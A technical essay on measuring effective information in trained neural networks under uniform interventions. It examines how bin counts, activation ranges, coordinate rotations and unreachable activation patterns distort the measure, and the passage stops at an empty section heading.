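# Maximum-entropy interventions on neural network activations and the off-manifold problem

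## Effective information and the idea of an intervention distribution

Effective information (EI) measures how strongly one part of a system drives another. An experimenter sets the first part to each of its possible states with equal probability and records what the second part does. EI is high if each setting produces a distinct result, and zero if the results are random or the same for every setting. The measure comes from neuroscience, and researchers have since applied it to logic circuits, graphs and artificial neural networks.

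An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its activation. One common function changes negative sums to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output fits a set of examples. The activations of all the units in a layer at one moment form an activation pattern. In a plain feedforward network, where signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, the pattern in one layer determines the pattern in the next. The weights therefore determine what effect any pattern would have, but how often a pattern occurs also depends on the data.

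Most of the activation patterns a layer could hold are off-manifold, meaning that they lie outside the region of activation space that the network occupies on its data. If an experimenter gives every pattern equal weight, nearly all the interventions will be off-manifold, and the resulting effective information (EI) may describe what the wiring could do rather than what the network does. Judging how much this matters requires the definition of EI, which relies on some information theory.

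### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The entropy of a variable $X$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. A variable with $n$ states has its highest entropy, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ are equally likely. The maximum-entropy distribution under given constraints is the one that assumes the least beyond them. If the only constraint is that the variable has a finite set of states, this is the uniform distribution.

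Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once we know $X$. The mutual information is 1 bit if $Y$ always copies a fair coin $X$, and 0 if $Y$ is a second, unrelated coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot by itself show whether $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$, or the two are only correlated. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who has done much to develop EI, gives an example in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, where he notes that swimwear sales in June could predict air conditioner sales in July, though neither causes the other.

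Claude Shannon introduced mutual information to study communication channels. A channel is a fixed table of probabilities $p(y|x)$, one for each output given each input. The table alone does not determine $I(X;Y)$, because the mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon's capacity is the value under the best possible usage:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A channel that flips one bit in ten at random has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use, which the sender reaches by sending zeros and ones equally often. Using all inputs equally does not always reach capacity. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel describes a system of four states in which the first three scatter evenly among themselves and the fourth always returns to itself. Setting the system to each state equally often gives 0.81 bits of effective information. Setting it to the fourth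 state half the time raises the information to 1 bit, the system's capacity.

### From one intervention to a distribution of them

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y|X=x)$ describes the cases in which $X$ happens to equal $x$, while $P(Y|do(X=x))$ describes what happens when someone forces $X$ to equal $x$. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that, in a causal diagram, the intervention removes the arrow that points into $X$ and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. For example, if a shop gave away swimwear in June, it would cut the link between swimwear and hot weather, and air-conditioner sales in July would not change.

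One intervention shows the effects of only one setting, so to score the whole relationship between $X$ and $Y$, the experimenter has to try many settings and decide how much each should count. An intervention distribution is the set of probabilities with which the experimenter sets the variable to each of its values. In an ordinary A/B test, for example, half the visitors to a website get version A and half get version B. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, point out that intervening with a distribution stretches Pearl's notation, since the do-operator normally assigns a specific value. They add that nobody has to touch the system once its transition probabilities are available. The experiment can then be done on paper or, for a neural network, in a program that runs the weights on chosen patterns.

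The result is causal because the settings are chosen at random. Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* illustrates this with two groups of neurons, A and B. If the outputs of A are replaced with independent noise, B can no longer influence A, so any information the two still share must come from the effects of A on B. This argument doesn't require the settings to be equally likely, so weighting them equally needs a separate justification. For example, an A/B test that sends 90% of visitors to one version is still a randomised trial.

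### The definition and its parts

Effective information makes that further choice. It is the mutual information between cause and effect when the intervention distribution over the cause is uniform:

$$EI = I(X;Y) \quad \text{under } do(X \sim \text{uniform})$$

Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ states. Since every setting has probability $1/n$, the definition of mutual information gives

$$EI = H(Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x H(Y|do(x))$$

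where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the effects pooled over all the settings. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 n$ splits this into two brackets:

$$EI = \Big[\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x H(Y|do(x))\Big] - \Big[\log_2 n - H(Y)\Big]$$

Divided by $\log_2 n$, the first bracket becomes a coefficient called determinism and the second a coefficient called degeneracy, each between 0 and 1. So

$$EI = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})$$

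Determinism is 1 when every setting has a certain result and 0 when every setting is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 0 when the pooled effects are spread evenly over all the states and 1 when every setting leads to the same state. A few four-state systems, where effective information is at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, show how the two trade off.

| What the states do | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
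|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to a successor of its own | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two scatter evenly over the same three states; the other two lead to the fourth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
| Each leads to a random state | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| All lead to the same state | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row is the most relevant to neural networks. It shows that a system can be perfectly predictable and still score zero, because every setting produces the same result. If the units of a feedforward layer take finitely many values and the experimenter records them in full, determinism is always 1, and the layer can lose EI only when different patterns produce the same result.

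EI also depends on the factor $\log_2 n$. Hoel compares a two-position light switch that turns a bulb on or off with a 256-position dial that sets a bulb to one of 256 brightness levels. Both are deterministic and have no degeneracy, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. Hoel regards this difference as a virtue of the measure, since the dial exerts finer control. EI therefore depends on which states the experimenter counts as possible.

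### The flickering lamp

Hoel's simplest noisy example, also from The Intrinsic Perspective, is a lamp with a faulty bulb. The bulb lights 80% of the time when the switch is up and never when it is down. These probabilities are the mechanism, and they stay fixed below.

An experimenter now sets the switch up or down on the toss of a fair coin. The bulb is on in 40% of trials, so the entropy of its state is 0.971 bits. Knowing that the switch is up leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of an 80/20 split; knowing that it is down leaves none. The average is 0.361 bits, and

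$$EI = 0.971 - 0.361 = 0.61 \text{ bits}$$

Determinism is 0.639 and degeneracy is 0.029, so the flicker accounts for most of the loss. The degeneracy arises because "off" can follow from either position of the switch, while "on" can follow from only one.

Now suppose a household uses the lamp instead of the experimenter, and people flip the switch for reasons unconnected with the state of the bulb. Observing them then yields the same 80% and 0% as intervening would. If the switch is up for a fraction $p$ of the time, the mutual information is $h(0.8p) - 0.722p$, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$.

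| Share of time the switch is up | Share of time the bulb is on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.06 bits |
| 10% | 8% | 0.33 bits |
| 50% | 40% | 0.61 bits |
| 90% | 72% | 0.21 bits |
| 99% | 79.2% | 0.02 bits |

The wiring is the same in every row. In a house where nobody ever turns the switch down, the mutual information would be exactly zero, and an observer would see a flickering bulb with nothing to connect it to the switch. Hoel's position in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* is that how often people use a switch has no bearing on its causal connection to the bulb, and that a uniform intervention distribution rightly screens this information out. Yuan and colleagues make the same point algebraically. If $T_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ leads to state $j$, then

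$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\log_2\frac{n\,T_{ij}}{\sum_k T_{kj}}$$

and no term in the formula refers to how often any state occurs.

This is a good reason to fix the intervention distribution in advance but a weaker reason to fix it at 50/50, because an experimenter who always used 10/90 would also get a number that did not depend on the household's habits. The lamp's capacity does not depend on them either. It is 0.618 bits, reached when the switch is up about 44% of the time. The 50/50 distribution gives 0.610 bits, so the choice hardly matters for the lamp. In Hoel's four-state system the gap was 0.19 bits, and nothing guarantees that it stays small in a system with many more states. Hoel also favors equal weighting because the experimenter needs no prior knowledge of what each state does and no state is left out of the assessment.

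### Where the measure came from

Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information in 2003, in *Measuring information integration*. They wanted to know how far a group of neurons acts as a whole, so they measured how much one half of the group, A, could affect the other half, B. Tononi's 2004 paper describes the procedure, which is to try every combination of firing patterns as output from A and see how varied B's responses are. The experimenter has to go beyond the patterns that A happens to produce, because the theory concerns the brain's capacity to integrate information, regardless of what it is doing at the time.

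In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi put the measure to a different use, applying it to causal models of simple systems. They related its value to determinism, degeneracy and the number of states, and found that a coarser description of a system can score higher than a finer one, which they called causal emergence. Hoel's 2017 paper restated EI entirely in terms of interventions, named the intervention distribution and drew the parallel with Shannon's capacity. By then other researchers had published closely related measures, including Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's "information flow" (2008).

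The systems in the 2013 and 2017 papers have only a handful of logic gates or states, so it is reasonable to try every state. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) describes alternatives. An experimenter could use the observational distribution, which is the probabilities with which states occur when the system runs by itself, or could try only states close to the system's actual state. Comolatti and Hoel concede that the maximum-entropy distribution, taken literally, includes "very distant and unlikely possible states of affairs". They still find it workable where the modeller has already narrowed the model to sensible possibilities, such as a set of neuronal connections.

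That defence is harder to sustain for a trained network. The network's units and connections form a clearly bounded model, but a layer of only 100 two-valued units has about $10^{30}$ possible patterns, and a run over a million images produces at most a million of them. The data also act on each layer through the layers before it, much as an experimenter would, producing some patterns often, others rarely and most never. Hoel allowed for something like this in 2017, when he wrote that nature may intervene on a system with statistical regularities of its own. This leaves open which intervention distribution an experimenter should use for a trained network.

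## How effective information is measured on a network layer

In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) applied effective information (EI) to trained neural networks. They set all the units in one layer to random values, recorded the next layer's activations, and computed the mutual information between the two layers. In the notation of the definition, $X$ is the activation pattern in the randomized layer and $Y$ is the pattern in the next.

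The random values replace data because Marrow and colleagues wanted a measure that depends only on the network, since a network must also handle inputs from outside its training set. But their procedure requires a range for each unit, a number of bins and a set of axes, and the result in bits depends on all three.

### From random noise to a number of bits

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose a lowest and a highest value for every unit. A sigmoid unit, whose activation function squeezes any sum into the interval from 0 to 1, gets that interval.
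2. Give each unit in the first layer a random value from its range. Every value in the range is equally likely, and the units are independent of each other.
3. Run this pattern through the weights and the activation functions to get the pattern in the next layer. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten million times.
4. Cut the range of each unit into equal bins and replace each value with the number of its bin, so that a pattern becomes a short list of whole numbers.
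5. Count how often each list occurs in the first layer, how often each occurs in the next, and how often each pair occurs together. Convert the counts to frequencies and compute the entropies.

The last step uses an equivalent form of mutual information,

$$EI = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. Suppose that each layer has a single unit, and that the second unit simply copies the first. With 8 bins, all three entropies are 3 bits, so EI is 3 bits. With 64 bins it is 6 bits.

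Marrow and colleagues tried this on two standard classification tasks. The Iris task is to identify a flower's species from four measurements, and the MNIST task is to identify a handwritten digit from an image. For Iris they used a network with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units, and for MNIST one with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5. They shrank the MNIST images from 28 by 28 pixels to 5 by 5 and left out the digits 5 to 9, solely to make EI feasible to compute.

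The main experiments used sigmoid units without biases (constants that many networks add to each unit's sum). The team trained each network three times from different starting weights, for 4,000 passes through the Iris data or 500 through MNIST. They also tested networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, and with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which changes negative sums to zero.

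They judged the training curves by eye and found that EI changed most while the networks' error was falling fastest, and was roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. Layers trained on MNIST diverged from one another more than layers trained on Iris, and surplus hidden layers hardly changed.

### Scoring one connection at a time

The team also defined two sums over single connections. For sensitivity, the experimenter randomises one unit $X_i$ while the other units in its layer stay at 0, measures the mutual information between $X_i$ and one unit $Y_j$ of the next layer, and adds up the results for all pairs. For $EI_{parts}$, the experimenter randomises the whole first layer at once and then adds up the same pairwise terms:

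$$EI_{parts} = \sum_{i,j} I(X_i;Y_j) \quad \text{under } do(X \sim \text{uniform})$$

The definitions of the two sums look almost identical, but deep-ei, the documentation for the team's software, specifies what the other units do in each case.

Marrow and colleagues define a layer's degeneracy as its sensitivity minus its EI. It is measured in bits, unlike the degeneracy coefficient in the original theory, which lies between 0 and 1. They define feedforward integrated information as EI minus $EI_{parts}$, and use it to estimate how much of a layer's effect comes from its units acting jointly.

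| Layer | EI | Sensitivity | $EI_{parts}$ | Degeneracy | EI minus $EI_{parts}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, each copied by its own output | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One output, on if at least one of two inputs is on | 0.81 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| One output, on if exactly one of two inputs is on | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One input, copied by two outputs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the third row, neither input gives any information about the output when the other is random, so $EI_{parts}$ misses the whole effect. In the fourth row, it counts the same bit twice. Marrow and colleagues note that their measure of joint effects can be negative, and they read a negative value as a sign that the joint effects are mostly noisy. But the fourth row has no noise, and the outputs determine the input exactly. The team describes degeneracy as information lost where connections overlap, yet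 it is 1 bit here although nothing is lost. Both measures therefore mix real interaction between units with double counting.

The standard way to separate the two is partial information decomposition, which splits information into redundant, unique and synergistic (joint) parts. Marrow and colleagues avoided it because the number of terms grows very quickly as units are added. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) has since used the idea to split EI into unique and synergistic contributions under the same maximum-entropy interventions.

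Some software uses the name "effective information" for a different quantity. The torch-foresight package, for example, turns each unit's outgoing weights into a set of probabilities and measures how far these sets differ, on average, from their pooled average. This takes little compute and needs no injected noise or bins, but it ignores what the activation functions do to a signal.

### Why the method stops at small layers

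A layer of $n$ units with $B$ bins each has $B^n$ possible patterns. The experimenter has to estimate how often each pattern occurs, alone and together with each pattern in the next layer, so ten million samples quickly become too few as $n$ or $B$ grows.

| Units in the layer | Patterns with 8 bins | Samples per pattern | Patterns with 64 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 2,441 | 17 million |
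| 5 | 32,768 | 305 | 1.1 billion |
| 6 | 262,144 | 38 | 69 billion |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 0.01 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 25 | $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ |

When there are too few samples, each of the $N$ samples can fall on a pattern of its own, so the estimates of $H(X)$ and $H(X,Y)$ both equal $\log_2 N$. They cancel, and the formula returns $H(Y)$, the entropy of the output, instead of the correct value, $H(Y) - H(Y|X)$. The omitted term $H(Y|X)$ is not zero even though the network is deterministic, because two inputs in the same bins can produce outputs in different bins.

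This explains a curve in the appendix to the same paper's preprint, which shows how the EI estimate changes with the number of samples at 8 bins per unit. The estimate rises at first because it follows the output entropy, which also needs enough samples to reach its full value. It then falls as input patterns begin to repeat and the missing term starts to lower it, and finally levels off. In layers of up to six units, it had levelled off by ten million samples. The appendix calls computing EI in general "a much harder problem" than computing $EI_{parts}$.

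The first layer of the MNIST network has 25 units. Even with 8 bins per unit, an experimenter would need something like 200 billion samples before a binned pattern repeats. But the output has only six units, so its entropy settles much sooner and the estimate levels off at $H(Y)$. The estimate appears to have converged, but the value is wrong. The error may be small when the weights are small, since few patterns then straddle the edge of an output bin. Whether the error is small or large, taking more samples on any practical scale wouldn't reveal it.

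Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied the same estimator on networks with two-valued units, where binning is unnecessary. In a test with 1,000 samples of independent random bits, the estimated entropy fell below the true value once that value reached about seven bits, and it levelled off at $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. They cite earlier theory that estimating the entropy of a variable with $k$ possible values takes on the order of $k^2/(\log_2 k)^2$ samples. By this rule, 10,000 test images are enough for ten two-valued units.

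A unit with 8 bins has as many possible values as three binary units combined. By the same rule, five 8-bin units would need about 5 million samples, and six would need about 200 million. Ten million samples are therefore enough for the hidden layers of the Iris network but not for those of the MNIST network. I treat this as a warning rather than a refutation, because the rule covers the worst case and the errors in $H(X)$ and $H(X,Y)$ partly offset each other.

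$EI_{parts}$ is much easier to compute. It needs one table of $B^2$ cells per connection, and every sample contributes to every table. The preprint reports values for a layer of 30 units feeding another 30, with up to 256 bins, though at 256 bins the estimate could take millions of samples to settle. For larger layers, the team estimated $EI_{parts}$ at twenty sample sizes from 100,000 to 2 million, fitted the curve $A/s^{\alpha} + C$, where $s$ is the number of samples, and used the curve's value at $s = 10^{15}$. They could extrapolate this way because $EI_{parts}$ falls steadily as samples accumulate. The full EI rises before it falls, so it can't be extrapolated in the same way.

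### What the bins contribute

The bins make counting possible and also keep EI finite. If a deterministic network has continuous activations and the experimenter records them with perfect precision, the mutual information between two layers is normally infinite, because one exact real number can carry unlimited information. Marrow and colleagues reply that this result assumes infinitely many bins, and that EI has a definite value when the number of bins is finite.

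That is right for a given number of bins, but the value keeps growing as bins are added. The copying unit gained one bit with each doubling, and Marrow and colleagues' curves for single connections also get taller with more bins. They point out that the curves keep the same shape, so comparisons at a fixed number of bins remain meaningful.

In the preprint, $EI_{parts}$ for the layer of 30 units approached nearly the same value for any sufficiently large number of bins. This happens because the other 29 inputs are random when the experimenter scores one connection, and the noise they add limits how much information finer bins can reveal. When the experimenter scores the whole layer jointly, every input is known, so there is no such noise.

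Binning has caused similar trouble in the wider literature. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) argues that an estimator's settings, such as bin width, often bias estimates of mutual information in deep networks by more than the effect under study. It proposes recording only which ReLU units are on, so that the weights determine the boundaries between categories and nobody has to choose a bin width. An experimenter could record the response to random noise in the same way, but would still have to choose the noise distribution. In large layers, there would also still be too few samples to estimate the information, since almost every sample would have its own on/off pattern.

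### How wide the range should be

To set a continuous unit uniformly, an experimenter has to say between which limits. Take a linear unit that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ and adds a little Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$y = wx + \varepsilon$$

The noise keeps the information finite, so no bins are necessary. Let the experimenter draw $x$ uniformly from an interval of length $L$. Then

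$$EI = h(y) - h(y|x)$$

where $h$ is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. Once $x$ is fixed, only the noise is uncertain, and the entropy of Gaussian noise is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. If the noise is small compared with $|w|L$, then $y$ is almost uniform over an interval of length $|w|L$, and a uniform variable on such an interval has entropy $\log_2(|w|L)$. Therefore

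$$EI \approx \log_2(|w|L) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$$

Doubling either $L$ or the weight adds one bit, so a unit with a strong connection and a narrow range can score the same as one with a weak connection and a wide range.

A saturating unit behaves in the opposite way. Suppose $y = \tanh(x)$ and the experimenter sorts the output into 8 equal bins between −1 and 1. When $L$ is large, nearly every input produces an output close to −1 or 1. About half the outputs fall in the lowest bin and half in the highest, so the output gives only the sign of the input, which is one bit of information. The table compares this unit with the linear unit for $w = 1$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and an interval centred on zero.

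| Length of the range $L$ | EI of the linear unit | EI of the binned tanh unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 bits | 2.69 bits |
| 4 | 6.6 bits | 2.75 bits |
| 8 | 7.6 bits | 2.18 bits |
| 20 | 8.9 bits | 1.61 bits |
| 200 | 12.2 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 2,000 | 15.6 bits | 1.01 bits |

Both units stay the same from row to row. As the range widens, one unit's score rises, while the other's rises slightly and then falls, so no single correction factor could make results from different ranges comparable.

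In some networks, the architecture limits a layer's activations to a known range. If a sigmoid layer feeds another layer, its outputs always lie between 0 and 1, the range Marrow and colleagues used. The input layer has no activation function before it, so the user has to supply its limits, according to the package's PyPI page, *Tools for examining the causal structure of artificial neural networks*.

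According to the *Source code for deep_ei*, the package sets the range for other units, using 0 to 10 for ReLU units and −10 to 10 for units without an activation function. The full EI calculation discards any sample in which an output exceeds its range. The package can fit the output range to the values that actually occur, but its documentation advises "great caution" with that option.

These defaults can affect results. Marrow and colleagues report that the EI of a single connection peaks at a weight of $e$ (about 2.72) for sigmoid units, about 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. They conclude that the most important weights in a network may not be the largest. Sigmoid and tanh units have a peak because they saturate, with a large weight pushing most outputs to the end of the scale. Saturation doesn't explain the ReLU peak, because a ReLU unit never saturates at high values.

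Limiting both units to the range from 0 to 10 is enough to make EI peak at a weight of 1. With 8 bins and a weight of 1, the output copies the input and EI is 3 bits. With a weight of 2, every input above 5 gives an output above 10. The package discards those samples, which leaves four input bins and lowers EI to 2 bits. If the output range ran to 20, with bins of the same width, EI would stay at 3 bits. The claim that a weight of 1 is the most informative therefore depends on giving both units the same range.

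### Units without an upper limit

A ReLU unit has no largest output, and maximizing entropy does not determine a range for it. A uniform distribution from 0 to $R$ has entropy $\log_2 R$, which grows without limit as $R$ does, so for any candidate distribution there is a wider one with higher entropy.

*The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) raised this problem for Φ, the quantity that integrated information theory identifies with the level of consciousness. Calculating Φ also begins by setting a system to each of its possible states with equal probability. Barrett and Mediano object that this makes no sense for an infinite set of states unless the set is closed and bounded. Their example is a neuron's membrane potential, for which nobody can state precise absolute limits. Dividing the potential into bins would help only if there were one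 correct way to do it.

Adding a constraint restores a maximum, but the maximum-entropy distribution depends on the constraint. It is exponential for a non-negative variable with a fixed mean, and Gaussian for a variable that can take any real value and has a fixed variance. The maximum-entropy principle therefore doesn't determine an intervention distribution for a ReLU unit until someone adds information from another source about the size of its activations.

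A computer stores each activation in a finite number of bits, so one could apply the definition literally by making every storable number equally likely. I know of nobody who proposes this, and it would make many activations absurdly large. The standard 32-bit format spaces its numbers roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from far below $10^{-37}$ to above $10^{38}$, so about 49% of the positive ones are greater than 10.

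A bounded unit avoids the problem of infinite range, but its uniform distribution still depends on which variable describes the unit. A sigmoid unit turns a weighted sum $z$ into an activation $a$. If the experimenter makes $a$ uniform between 0 and 1, 80% of the interventions put it between 0.1 and 0.9. If $z$ is uniform between −10 and 10 instead, only 22% do, and most of the rest drive the unit almost fully on or off. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a finite list of states, because relabelling the states leaves equal probabilities equal.

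How much this matters depends on how the measure is used. Barrett and Mediano hold Φ to a strict standard because the theory presents it as a property of the physical system, independent of any observer. For EI as a research tool, a convention could be enough, provided everyone followed it. Even so, comparisons between networks with different activation functions would depend on the convention. If the range is 10 for ReLU and 2 for tanh, and both units feed the linear unit above, the difference in range alone gives the ReLU unit $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, more EI.

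*Causal Geometry* (Pavel Chvykov and Hoel, 2020) extends EI to continuous systems and defines it as an average over the interventions that the experimenter can carry out or model. Laboratory equipment limits these interventions because it can only change a voltage or temperature so far. In a neural network, the experimenter can set any unit to any number, so the experimenter's ability alone doesn't limit the range of interventions.

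### The same network in different coordinates

Even when the range is agreed, independent noise depends on the axes along which the experimenter applies it. This matters most in a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Its blocks pass information through the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each block reads and adds its results to.

Write $h$ for the vector in the stream, and let $R$ be a rotation. Suppose that someone replaces $h$ with $Rh$ everywhere. Each block that writes to the stream with weights $W_{out}$ now uses $RW_{out}$, and each block that reads with $W_{in}$ now uses $W_{in}R^\top$, where $R^\top$ is the reverse rotation. The blocks receive exactly what they received before:

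$$(W_{in}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{in}h$$

The output is therefore the same for every input. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the more general fact that any invertible change of coordinates leaves a network's function unchanged if the next layer undoes it, although it can drastically change how the activations vary. They add that a given architecture's normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, leave only rotations as exact symmetries.

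Independent uniform noise fills a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. After the rotation, the noise fills a box aligned with the new axes, which is tilted in the old coordinates. The network therefore receives different interventions, even though it computes the same function.

Rotating the box can change EI by anything from nothing to several bits. If the next layer is linear, has as many units as the stream has dimensions and loses no information, then with small noise EI depends only on the box's volume, so rotation doesn't change it. If a single linear unit reads from the stream, rotation can matter slightly. For example, suppose the box is two-dimensional with sides of length 2, and the unit reads the first coordinate. In the original box, the unit's input is uniform between −1 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the input's distribution peaks at 0 and extends to ±1.41, which adds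 0.22 bits. In any number of dimensions, the gain for one such unit stays below about 0.26 bits.

Tilting the box can raise the EI of a unit with a threshold from zero to a positive value. Suppose the unit switches on only when the first coordinate exceeds 1. No point in the original box meets that condition, so the unit's EI is zero. Some points near the corners of the tilted box do, so the unit switches on in 4.3% of trials and its EI rises to 0.26 bits.

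The largest changes occur when the experimenter fits the range of each axis to the activations. Suppose the activations fill a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, parallel to one of the axes. A box fitted to this strip has an area of 100. After a 45-degree rotation, the strip runs diagonally and extends about 71 units along each axis, so the fitted box has an area of about 5,100. For the linear layer that loses no information, this adds $\log_2 51$, or 5.7 bits, to the effective information. Almost all of the added area contains no activations.

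Marrow and colleagues' networks avoid the problem of rotation. Their sigmoid function acts on each unit separately, so the units provide natural axes, and a rotated layer would generally compute something else. ReLU layers also have natural axes, but they have no natural scale. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 4 and dividing the weights out of it by 4 doesn't change the network's function. In a chain of three ReLU units with both weights equal to 1, each connection has an EI of 3 bits when measured with the package's range and 8 bins. Changing the weights to 4 and ¼ leaves the chain's output the same, but the EI of each connection falls to 1 bit, because inputs above 2.5 on the first connection now produce outputs beyond the range, and outputs on the second fill only a quarter of it.

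### How the theory of linear systems handles the range

Theorists who work with continuous systems have dealt with $L$ openly. Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, consider a system with $n$ continuous variables that evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They set $x_t$ uniformly in a box with sides of length $L$ and obtain

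$$EI = \ln\frac{|\det A|\,L^n}{(2\pi e)^{n/2}\det(\Sigma)^{1/2}}$$

With one variable, this is the formula for the linear unit, in natural logarithms instead of bits. The determinant of $A$ measures how much the system expands or shrinks volumes. A rotation does neither, so the invertible linear layer above gave the same result in the tilted box.

Liu and colleagues describe $L$ as a hyperparameter that the researcher picks, requiring only that it exceed the largest value of $x_t$ over the period of interest. The box takes this form partly for convenience. Yuan and colleagues explain in their survey that it makes a uniform distribution easy to define and makes it possible to evaluate the integral.

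Because $L$ enters as $L^n$, widening the range increases EI more for a system with more variables. Liu and colleagues correct for this by dividing EI by $n$, as *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) had already done. The resulting average still contains the term $\ln L$, whatever the system's size, so the term cancels when they subtract the average for a detailed description of a system from the average for a coarser one.

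The cancellation works only if $L$ is the same for both descriptions, so the choice of units matters again. Suppose the "coarser" description is just the original with every variable divided by 10. Its noise is then ten times smaller. If the experimenter still intervenes across the full length $L$, the score per variable rises by $\ln 10$, even though the two descriptions carry the same information. Liu and colleagues recognise that shrinking the variables could raise the score without limit, and add a constraint on how much uncertainty the new description may remove.

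Subtraction could also help with a neural network. If an experimenter measures the same linear layer before and after training, with the same range and noise, $L$ cancels in the difference between the two scores. A single score still depends on $L$, so subtraction can't determine how strongly one layer drives the next. It also doesn't help once units saturate, as in the tanh example.

For nonlinear systems with small noise, Liu and colleagues replace $A$ with the gradient matrix, which describes how the system responds to small changes around its current state $x_t$. This gives each state its own score. A tanh layer scores high when its units are near the middle of their range, and the score falls without limit as they saturate, because it depends on the logarithm of a gradient that shrinks towards zero. To get a single score for the whole layer, the experimenter has to choose which activation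 patterns to include and average over them.

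## Activation patterns that never occur and what they do to the measure

Effective information (EI) gives equal weight to every activation pattern within the ranges the experimenter chose. A trained network produces only some of these patterns. The others can raise or lower EI, depending on how the next layer responds to them.

### The box, the reachable patterns and the data

An activation pattern of $n$ units is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The patterns in which every unit stays within its range form a box, which uniform noise covers evenly. The reachable patterns are the subset of the box that some possible input to the network would produce. The patterns that occur when the network runs on a particular data set are a subset of the reachable ones.

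Marrow and colleagues randomise a layer because a network must also handle inputs from outside its training set. That is a reason to include the middle set, the patterns that some input can produce but the data lack. It doesn't justify including patterns that no input can produce.

Their Iris network contains many of the latter. Its first hidden layer has five units, which all depend on the same four flower measurements. Let $z_i$ be the weighted sum that unit $i$ receives. Five sums built from four numbers always satisfy a linear equation,

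$$a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + a_3z_3 + a_4z_4 + a_5z_5 = 0$$

whose coefficients depend on the weights. The reachable patterns therefore lie on a surface of at most four dimensions inside a five-dimensional box. Such a surface has no volume, so a random pattern lands on it with probability zero.

Binning counts more activation patterns as reachable, because a cell (a combination of bins) is reachable if the surface passes through any part of it. With 8 bins per unit, the box has $8^5 = 32{,}768$ cells. If we start from a reachable cell and move one bin in every unit at once, up where $a_i$ is positive and down where it is negative, the left side of the equation increases and can no longer be zero. Further steps only increase it, so each diagonal row of cells contains at most one reachable cell. There are $8^5 - 7^5 = 15{,}961$ such rows, so at least 51% of the interventions go to cells that no flower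 measurements could produce.

A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) defines a layer's reachable set as all the internal states that token sequences can produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out that this set is countable, like the whole numbers, so there are unreachable states throughout the space. They prove that adding a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers meant to change the model's behaviour) to the activations almost surely produces one of these unreachable states.

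But the theorem sets no minimum size for the vector. Even a vector too small to affect anything makes the pattern unreachable, so exact reachability is too strict a test for a language model. A useful test needs some tolerance, such as a bin width, but then counting prompts and cells can't determine which cells are reachable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers with 8 bins each has about $10^{3699}$ cells, so there are more prompts than cells. Whether the prompts reach every cell depends on how the network maps prompts to activations.

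### Wrong ranges, wrong frequencies and broken correlations

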